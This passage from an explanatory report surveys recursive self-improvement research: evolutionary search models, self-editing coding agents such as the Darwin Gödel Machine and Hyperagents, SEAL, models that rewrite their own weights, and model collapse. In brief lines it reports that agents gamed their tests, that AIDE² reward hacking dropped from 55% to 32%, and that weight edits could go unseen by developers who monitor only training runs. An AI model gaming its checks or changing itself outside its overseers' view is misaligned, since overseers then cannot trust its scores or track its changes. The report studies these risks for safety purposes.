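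FunSearch did not benefit from larger language models, but AlphaEvolve performed better as its model improved. If the search did not benefit from better models, building one would not help it find the next improvement.

### How much faster is directed search?

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare three ways a population can adapt when its environment changes. In each generation, every individual takes one of two actions, a or b. The same action succeeds for every individual in a generation, and only those that chose it reproduce.

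Action a succeeds with probability p, and each member of a lineage inherits a probability f of choosing it over the other action. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time the other one succeeded. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest when f equals p, so its members split between the two actions in proportion to each action's chance of success.

Growth regret is the growth a lineage loses by behaving in any other way:

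R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The logarithms are natural. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, regret is about 0.081, so the lineage falls behind an ideal one by about 8% per generation. Close to the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between f and p, so reducing regret to 1% of its initial value requires reducing the gap to about a tenth of its initial size.

In the simulation, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new ideal behaviour, f = 0.6, and all the others still have f = 0.4. Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms:

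- **Darwinian evolution.** Nobody's inherited behaviour changes. The population adapts only because the rare lineage with the right behaviour grows faster and eventually outnumbers the other.
- **Lamarckian evolution.** The badly adapted lineage also learns, and its offspring inherit what it learned. Learning closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation. With λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.20 becomes 0.18 and then 0.162.
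- **Agent-directed evolution.** Before learning, the lineage makes n variants of its behaviour. Each closes a random share of the gap, anywhere from nothing up to a maximum ρ, and an evaluator keeps the variant closest to the ideal. With ρ = 0.5, a variant might close 30% of a gap of 0.20, leaving 0.14. Learning then reduces this to 0.126.

Lo and Zhao measure long-run speed with an adaptation rate, κ. If κ is 0.2, regret shrinks by a factor of e^−0.2 per generation, or about 18%. They prove that:

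κD = 2Δ

κL = −2 log(1 − λ)

κA = κL + 2Gn(ρ)

The letters D, L and A stand for the three mechanisms, and Δ is the initial regret of the badly adapted lineage, here 0.081. Gn(ρ) is the average gain from the best of n variants, which equals the average of −log(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. For one variant and ρ = 0.5, Gn(ρ) is about 0.31, so κA is about 0.21 + 0.61 = 0.82, compared with 0.21 for learning alone and 0.16 for selection alone.

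They ran 200,000 simulations with these settings and measured the average number of generations each mechanism took to reduce regret to a given share of its initial value.

| Mechanism | To 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the right behaviour is rare at the start. The relative size of the well-adapted lineage grows by about 8% per generation, so it needs roughly 114 generations to go from 1 in 10,000 to half the population. If the lineage started at 1 in 100, reaching the 1% target would take about 84 generations instead of about 141. The other two mechanisms avoid this wait because the badly adapted majority can improve.

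The ranking also depends on how well the lineage learns. Lamarckian evolution has a higher long-run rate than Darwinian evolution only if λ is greater than 1 − e^−Δ, which is about 0.078 in this case. The simulation's value of 0.1 is not far above that. When Lo and Zhao set λ to 0.01, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations to reach the 1% target, while selection alone took 145.

In this model, each extra variant helps, but less than the one before. If each can close at most half the gap, the system would need three generations to reach 1% even with an unlimited number of variants. Search also uses resources. If a round of learning uses one unit and each variant uses 0.05, total resource use is lowest with five variants per generation when ρ is 0.5, three when it is 0.2, and none when it is 0.005. An agent that wants to save resources should therefore search less on harder problems, where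 each attempt achieves little.

### Do real searches fit the model?

Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves behaviour in the right direction and that only the distance is random. This assumption accounts for most of the speed advantage. With one variant per generation, there is no selection, so the entire drop from 22 generations to 6.2 comes from giving the lineage an extra step that is certain to help. Choosing among ten variants reduces the figure only to 3.9.

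The number of generations needed depends heavily on the share of variants that move the right way. Suppose the model is changed so that only some do, and the evaluator rejects the others and keeps the parent. If every variant is good, the rate formula gives about 5.6 generations to reach the 1% target (the simulated figure is slightly higher because it counts whole generations). If half are good, it gives about 9, and if only one in twenty is good, about 19, which is little better than the 22 for learning alone.

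Records of real searches suggest that many proposals contribute nothing to the final program. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs from four systems that use language models to evolve code. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the lineage of the best program typically had only six steps on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming problems. Most of the remaining effort went into branches that added nothing to the final result. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier.

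These figures show that progress from a language model's proposals is far less steady than in the equations. They don't give the share of variants that moved in the right direction, since a good edit can sit on a branch that later loses. The most common edits adjusted a number in the program, but edits that changed its overall design, made it more efficient or added an outside software library were more likely to raise the score.

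The model's other strong assumption is that the evaluator always picks the variant closest to the ideal. If it picked at random, ten variants would be no better than one. Lo and Zhao show that if the evaluator had the wrong target, extra variants would only bring the system to that target faster.

GenProg's tests were a poor evaluator in this sense, and the problem persists. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had scored well on the public tests for programming contests and rescored them on the private tests that decide the contest. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system called OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

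People can build better evaluators, but the work is slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research. They spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The model does not include this work, because its evaluator is correct from the start.

The comparison with Darwinian evolution has limits too. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so selection in their Darwinian population can only act on two existing behaviours, and the population could never adapt if no individual had the right one. The 145 generations are therefore weak evidence about an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which constantly creates new variants. A generation also has no fixed length, since testing an edited scaffold is much quicker than training a new model.

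### What stays the same while the programs improve

In Lo and Zhao's calculations, the agent can choose how many variants to make, but its learning ability and the reach of its variants never change. By the sixth generation it behaves much better than in the first, but is no better at finding the next improvement. Their results therefore describe how fast a system can approach a fixed goal with a fixed method.

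Most of the systems in this section keep the process that proposes changes fixed. GenProg used the same rules for mutation and crossover throughout, and FunSearch kept its language model's weights frozen. But AlphaEvolve can prompt its language model to write better instructions for proposing changes, which it evolves in a separate database. EvoX, another system in Pelleriti and colleagues' collection, adjusts its search strategy during a run. Both come closer to recursion, although the evaluator and the model's weights stay as people set them.

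## What have AI agents achieved by rewriting their own code?

Since 2024, researchers have built coding agents that edit their own scaffolds, test the results on a benchmark and build on the versions that work. The best-documented agent raised its score on a standard benchmark from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. None of these agents changed its underlying language model, and it is still unclear how much their gains build on one another.

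Programs that rewrite their own methods are older than language models. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, could create and modify its own rules of thumb. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EURISKO relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Many later systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, where the number of possible changes is enormous, and language models made that search much smaller.

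In 2024, Yin and colleagues presented the Gödel Agent, which modifies its own code while it runs. A year later, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison presented SICA, a coding agent that measures its performance on coding problems and then edits its own code. SICA always continues from its best version so far, so it can get stuck if every small change to that version makes it worse.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

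In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the Gödel machine's requirement to prove that each change is beneficial and tested changes on a benchmark instead. To avoid getting stuck, their system keeps an archive of earlier agents and can go back to almost any of them.

It starts with one simple agent, a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools. One runs commands on the computer. The other displays or overwrites whole files, so the agent has to rewrite an entire file to change a single line. Zhang and colleagues kept this agent basic to leave room for visible improvement.

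They ran the system separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that check whether the agent has fixed each one. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages, including C++, Rust and Python. In the Polyglot run, the agents used Claude to edit their own code and a cheaper model, o3-mini, to solve the exercises.

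Each run made 80 new agents, in the following way.

1. **Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. **Diagnosis.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the record of a task it failed and the hidden tests for that task. It chooses one general improvement and writes it up the way a programmer would request a new feature.
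3. **Editing.** The parent receives this request as an ordinary coding task, except that the code it has to change is its own.
4. **Testing.** The child attempts ten tasks to show that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a child that passes this check attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it goes on to 200 tasks in total.
5. **Archiving.** Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, about half of the children qualified.

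The rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, the weight is:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The chance of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The best solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The other two have no children. One solves 40% of its tasks and has a weight of 0.27, and the other solves 20% and has a weight of 0.05. The three agents' chances are about 24%, 65% and 11%. The system will usually try the 40% agent next, because it has already explored several changes to the best one.

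Continuing from weaker agents proved useful. Two agents in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have dropped this lineage at iteration 4.

Showing the hidden tests to o1 could leak answers into the agents' code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this, although the system gamed its own test in a separate experiment.

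### Scores, comparisons and cost

On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model.

The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot exercises used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the larger set doesn't seem harder. A more likely reason for the smaller gain is that the search picked the best of many agents on only 50 exercises, so some of the winner's score was luck.

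Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Each edit builds on the best agent so far, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |

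The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points when the starting agent made every edit, and letting the improved agents do the editing added another 11. So roughly 40% of the gain depended on recursive self-modification, and the rest came from searching with a fixed editor. The archive mattered more than either, since the score barely rose without it.

In this comparison, the full system's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The full system probably cost more partly because more of its children worked, and each working child went through more testing. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so at least the Polyglot result is repeatable.

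Zhang and colleagues tested whether the edits would help elsewhere by giving the finished scaffolds to other models. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised the score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. The same scaffold scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that the search had developed on Polyglot itself.

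The Polyglot scaffold transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 20.0%. On Polyglot, it raised the scores of two Claude models by just over one percentage point each, or about three exercises out of 225. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing a single file, so an agent may have little need to develop tools for navigating a large project.

### What the agents changed in themselves

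Some of the most useful edits were to the tool for viewing and editing files. One agent added an option to view only a chosen range of lines. A descendant of that agent then swapped the command that overwrote a whole file for one that replaces a specific passage. The new command makes no change if the passage appears more than once, because it could change the wrong one.

Another edit gave the agent a way to check its work. Some attempts had changed no files at all, or only test files, so the agent wrote a function that rejects a proposed fix unless it changes at least one file in the main program. After a rejection, the agent restores the original code, adds a note about what went wrong to its instructions and tries again, up to three attempts in total. The function doesn't check whether the fix works. Later agents produced several solutions and asked a language model to choose the best.

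In a third example, from a later system called Hyperagents, an agent built itself a memory. Its task was to predict whether a conference would accept or reject research papers, and it stored notes about its earlier versions. It noted that version 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, that version 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced, and that a later change had overcorrected, so that the agent now accepted 94% of papers. It used these notes to write new instructions with explicit grounds for rejection.

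All of these are readable changes to ordinary software, the kind a human programmer might make. "Rebuilding a cognitive function" currently means improving how an agent views files, checks its output or stores notes, without changing the underlying model.

### Choosing better parents and learning more from failures

An agent that solves many tasks may still produce poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores an agent by its whole branch of the family tree. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this method and compares it with the one it proposes.

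Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 20 of 60, while agent B solved 9 of 20 and its descendants solved 33 of 60. A scored higher than B, but A's whole branch solved 32 of 80 tasks, compared with 42 of 80 for B's. Because both rates are uncertain, the system draws a random number for each branch from a probability distribution centred near that branch's success rate, then extends the branch with the highest number. The distribution is narrower for branches with more results. At a standard setting, B's branch would draw the higher number about 94% of the time, so the system would occasionally extend A's instead.

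At each step, the Huxley-Gödel Machine also either tests an existing agent on another task or creates a new one. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to a power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents. With a power of 0.6, for example, 200 tests would allow about 24 agents. This keeps the archive from filling with agents that have had little testing.

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this search method but gives the agent more evidence about its failures. In the earlier systems, each edit starts from one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show an agent its attempts at two different tasks, so that it can look for a common weakness, or show it how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. In the second case, the agent adapts the useful behaviour to its own code without copying the other agent's files.

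Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this should help. Suppose a task depends on six parts of the scaffold, and one of them is faulty. An editor given only this failure has a one in six chance of picking the faulty part. If the agent fails another task because of the same fault, and the two tasks share only two parts, the chance rises to one in two. If the two failures have different causes, however, comparing them could point to the wrong part.

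Liu and colleagues tested both systems with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small language model. Each system used 200 task attempts and made 24 edits.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, with the Polyglot agents | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, with the Polyglot agents | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

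The Polyglot gain is large, and the Mendel agent also solved 93.3% of the full benchmark. The benefits carried over to other models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen, the scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised the score from 45.0% to 75.0%.

The smaller differences are less convincing. The two systems' SWE-bench scores differ by five points, which is three tasks in a 60-task set, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do few repeat runs. Their results also suggest a fair amount of noise. Without the comparisons between lineages, the Mendel system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the Huxley system's 77.9%, even though it still had a kind of evidence that the Huxley system lacked.

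### Making the editing procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a request for a change, and the agents could not alter it. Editing their own code is a coding task, though, so agents that got better at coding could also get better at editing themselves. Improvement in most other fields would not help in this way. For example, an agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at changing its own code.

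In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limit. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent solves the problem, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own code. For instance, if the meta agent finds that it keeps repeating old mistakes, it can give itself a record of past changes.

On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. Their advantage was on other kinds of tasks. In paper review, their typical accuracy over five runs was 71%, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing agent designed by people and zero for the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine. In another task, the agents wrote reward functions, the formulas that score how well a simulated robot is doing as it learns to move. Hyperagents raised the score on this task from 0.060 to 0.372, compared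 with 0.348 for a standard reward function.

In paper review, the starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would have scored much higher. When researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the new tasks by hand, it reached 59% in paper review and 0.348 in robotics, and the remaining gap between it and hyperagents was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that a system can adapt itself to new tasks about as well as those researchers adapted it by hand.

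Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had learned something general about making improvements. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics, stopped the meta agents from changing any further, and gave the hyperagents a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 attempts, the original meta agent typically produced no improvement, while the experienced ones raised the score from 0 to 0.63. Moving only the meta agent to the new task raised the score to 0.62, and moving only the task agent raised it to 0.10. This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can become better at improving agents and use that skill in a new field. However, some of the gain came from fixing a formatting failure, which was again the reason the starting score was zero.

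### A research agent that improves research agents

AIDE² applies the same approach to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for AI research tasks, each with a measurable objective. The outer loop rewrites the agent to make it more efficient at this work.

*From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review of influential papers on language models, reports that AIDE² found seven successive improvements in an eight-day run, including new ways of searching for solutions and a memory that compresses earlier material. The improvements also helped on four benchmarks not used in the search. Reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task properly, fell from 55% to 32%.

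AIDE² comes closest of these systems to doing the kind of work that produces better AI, but like the others, it could change only part of the process.

| System | What the agents could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their tools, instructions and working procedure | The language models, the benchmark, the diagnosis step, and the rules for the archive and for choosing parents |
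| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same | The language model, the benchmark and the search rules |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The same | The language model, the benchmark, the search rules and the kinds of evidence behind each edit |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for making changes | The language models, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | The language model, the objective and the testing budget |

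### Do the gains compound or level off?

For gains to compound, each new agent must be better than the last at finding improvements, by enough to make up for the remaining improvements being harder to find. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results give some support to the idea that later agents are better at finding improvements. When the starting agent made every edit, progress slowed early in the run, whereas the full system kept improving for longer. But Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run, and steady progress is weaker evidence of compounding than accelerating progress would be.

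In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues ran the full Hyperagents system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, this time letting the meta agents keep changing. The experienced hyperagents had a faster start but little or no lasting advantage. They reached 0.64, and hyperagents starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The beginners may have caught up because they also improved their meta agents during the run, which would count in favour of self-modification. Alternatively, both groups may have approached the limit of what the model could do with any scaffold. A human-designed grader scored 0.67 on the same test, so the experienced agents may have had little room to show an advantage.

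AIDE² produced a similarly uncertain result. One of the research agents it had discovered took over the outer loop and continued to find improvements, but the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to tell whether it did this better than the agent it replaced. A clear success would have been strong evidence of compounding, because the product of one round would have been better at carrying out the next.

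The underlying model appears to limit how much an agent can improve by rewriting its own code. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let a frozen model rewrite both its scaffold for playing text-based games and the strategy it used for the rewriting. Its progress score rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four games of moderate difficulty but did not improve on the hardest game. Zhou attributes this to the model being too weak for that game and receiving too little useful feedback to learn from its attempts.

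Switching to a newer model can also improve an agent more than searching for better code does. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0% on SWE-bench after two weeks of editing its own code, while the starting agent in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used a newer model, scored 68.3% before any editing. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different sets of tasks and the newer model may have seen the benchmark's problems in training, but the 18-point gap is large.

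### Would repeated sampling do as well?

Some self-edits raise the score mainly by making the agent use more computing power on each task. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will succeed 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time if it makes three independent attempts and can always recognise a correct one. Anyone could add this retry loop to the original agent without searching through hundreds of edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents discovered on their own how to retry and how to select among several solutions, and its better agents cost more to run than the starting agent.

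A fair comparison would therefore give the original agent the same amount of computing power. The comparisons in *Darwin Gödel Machine* are with other search methods and with agents designed by people, so they do not show whether the original agent would do as well with equal computing power. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives each method the same computing power and feedback ("harness" is another word for scaffold). According to Zhou's summary of the results, automatic changes to the scaffold may do no better than simple repeated sampling and can severely overfit the tasks used in the search.

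*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gains from scaffold changes into overfitting, extra computation per task, and a remainder that could be real improvement. In many of the settings it examines, overfitting or extra computation accounts for a large share. It also finds that testing an agent on new tasks is not enough to separate these causes. An agent that has learned to make three attempts at each task will do so on any benchmark, so its advantage will carry over even if it has learned nothing else.

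This weakens the transfer results as evidence but does not explain every gain. Replacing one passage in a file takes less output than rewriting the whole file, so the improved file tool should help without any extra attempts. Hyperagents that had worked on other tasks also beat the original meta agent when each had 50 attempts to improve a grader. To find more changes of this kind, *Harness-Delta Attribution* recommends limiting costs during the search, so that an edit is not kept just because it makes the agent spend more.

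## Can AI systems change their own weights or build their successors?

Language models can already change their own weights, either by choosing the data for further training or by editing them directly. The gains so far are small or narrow. In one experiment, a model learned to write better data for its own training, but no experiment has clearly shown a model getting better at editing its weights directly. Models also do a growing share of the work of building new models, but people still set the research goals and supervise.

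An AI system that changes its own weights or builds its successor makes a deeper change than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, which rewrote its scaffold but left its language model frozen.

### A model that writes its own training data

Developers normally choose what a model trains on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let the model make part of that choice. Their method, SEAL, relies on fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, and can be used to teach a model new facts.

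1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. Zweiger and colleagues call this text a "self-edit".
2. A standard training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit.
3. The changed copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The model writes five self-edits for each passage. The program keeps the one whose copy scored best, and trains the original model to write more like it.

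The inner part of this loop (steps 1 to 3) changes what a copy of the model knows. The outer part (step 4) makes the model better at writing its own training data, so it is a small example of a system improving how it improves.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on a model with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned the model on a single passage at a time in one test and on 200 passages together in another.

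| Training data | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. In the single-passage test, adding the model's own statements raised the score by about six points, and learning to write better statements raised it by another seven. But further rounds of the outer loop brought diminishing returns. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model had quickly settled on one useful style, breaking a passage into simple facts.

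Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids. Here the self-edit selected ready-made ways of varying the examples and set training options, such as how strongly each example should change the weights. The share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%, or 29 out of 40 attempts. These attempts covered only eight puzzles, which they had picked because a human-designed configuration could solve them.

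SEAL is also slow. Testing one self-edit means fine-tuning a model and asking it questions, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of the outer loop required 750 of these tests.

### Forgetting

In the main experiments, Zweiger and colleagues discarded each changed copy after scoring it. When they kept updating one model on a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. New training alters weights that older knowledge depends on, so a model that repeatedly retrains itself can lose abilities that no one is currently testing.

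Later work has reduced the problem. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) start from a few saved examples of older material. The model writes more examples like them and records its own answers. During later training, the program scales down any change to the weights that conflicts with those answers. In tests on five language models, this method reduced forgetting more than existing methods did but did not eliminate it.

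SEAL also keeps its training algorithm fixed. A self-edit can specify only training data and settings, and the algorithm then computes how each weight should change. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the scaffold, but it keeps both restrictions.

### Editing the weights directly

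In November 2026, several groups reported that language models could change a network's weights without training it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science laboratory had named the technique "weight-space programming" in a blog post on 2 November. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a network that was failing to control a simulated car, and this repaired the network.

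In the post's most striking result, a small language model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1% after edits to only 0.016% of its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor can find such a change by trying many possibilities, without understanding what the weights do. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight editing, describes the skill as in its "infant phase", because models still cannot repair large language models precisely without seriously damaging their other abilities.

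In that work, a strong model edited a weaker network. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead had an open model with 27 billion weights edit itself. The model received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It could read and overwrite its weights and run itself up to 20 times per session, but the software blocked any form of training.

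The model's main fault was that many of its answers never ended. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. In one session, the model compared its internal activity on answers that finished with its activity on answers that did not, and then made this edit to two matrices (tables of weights) in an early layer:

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

Here W is a matrix that produces part of the layer's output, and u is a vector of length 1 that points from the average finished answer to the average unfinished one. The edit weakens uuᵀW, the part of W whose output lies along u, by 5%. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

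Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra check on reserved problems before the model submitted an edit. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions. Two of the three submitted edits produced statistically significant gains, of 4.0 and 6.6 points. The larger gain came from adding 0.5 to one group of weights in every layer of a certain type. Fewer answers hit the length limit after this change, so much of the improvement seems to come from reducing the repetition rather than from better mathematical reasoning.

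Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy only ever rose over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. If the sessions did not influence each other, three successful edits would come in rising order of accuracy by chance one time in six.

They also tested whether the model could repair damage. They made a copy of the model and filled eight rows of one matrix in it with strong random noise, after which the copy solved no problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix, which contained a weight 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Capping values only in the faulty matrix would have brought it to 55.0%, so the changes to the other 19 lowered accuracy. Because an undamaged model did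 the reasoning, the test doesn't show that a damaged model could repair itself.

Three smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The smallest made no edits, the next broke itself and withdrew its changes, and the third submitted an edit to its own weights that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they base this on a single session per task for each smaller model.

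### Letting the edited model make the next edit

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) lets edits accumulate. In each generation, the current model studies its answers to 500 new mathematics problems and writes eight candidate edits in separate sessions. Each edited model then attempts another 500 problems that the current model cannot read. If the best edited model beats the current one, its edit becomes permanent, and it writes the candidate edits for the next generation.

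Over five generations, accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and zero points. Some of this increase could again be luck from picking the best of several noisy scores. Accuracy on a separate test set, which played no part in the selection, is better evidence. It rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or about seven more problems in 500, but Zhang and Li give no margin of error.

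The process has the structure of recursive self-improvement, because the improved model takes over the work of improving. We don't know whether it does that work better than the original model would. *Darwin Gödel Machine* tested this with a comparison in which the starting agent made every edit, but Zhang and Li report no such comparison. The gains also shrank after the first generation, though this may only mean that the easiest edits had already been made.

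These experiments bear on Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The researchers expected that AI systems would not edit their own weights, and limited the plan to capabilities that models acquire through gradient descent, the standard training method.

SEAL is consistent with that expectation because gradient descent still computes its changes. The two self-editing experiments are not, so the expectation no longer holds for models in general. It may still describe how developers produce their best models, since edits that add a few points on mathematics problems cannot replace a training run. For safety planning, the low requirements may matter more than the size of the gains. Each of the sessions that produced Fan and colleagues' largest gains took a few hours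 on one graphics processor and required only the ability to run the model and overwrite its weights. A developer that monitored only its training runs could miss such a change.

### How a system can learn from its own output

A model that trains on its own output needs some way to make that output better than usual. The game-playing program AlphaZero does this by searching, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*.

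For any position, AlphaZero's network gives a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of the final result. The program then repeats this cycle:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to decide which moves to explore. This produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
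2. **Play.** The program picks its moves using π until the game ends. The result, z, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. **Distillation.** Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The sum covers all legal moves. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, and the search raises it to 60%. After training, the network might give the move 40% before any search. The next search then uses more of its simulations to explore what follows that move, so it can find things the previous search missed.

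Language models can learn in a similar way. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker picks out the correct ones, and the model trains on those. SEAL's outer loop works this way, using the changed copy's score as the check. In each case, something outside the model determines which outputs it learns from. For AlphaZero, this is the rules of the game, which determine who won.

### What happens without an outside check

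Quality can fall when a model trains on whatever the previous model produced. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement for that text, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Later models made more errors and produced less varied text. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

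This is called model collapse, and it begins with the loss of rare material. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of every 1,000, and each model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of those sentences contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor can't learn the fact, and neither can later models. Errors also accumulate, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were correct.

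In their main experiments, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the original data after the first generation. When they kept a random 10% of it, the decline was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared models trained only on the latest generated data with models trained on the original data and all the data generated so far.

They could work out the effect exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Let E be the error of the first model, which learns only from real data. After n generations:

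Replacing the data: error = n × E

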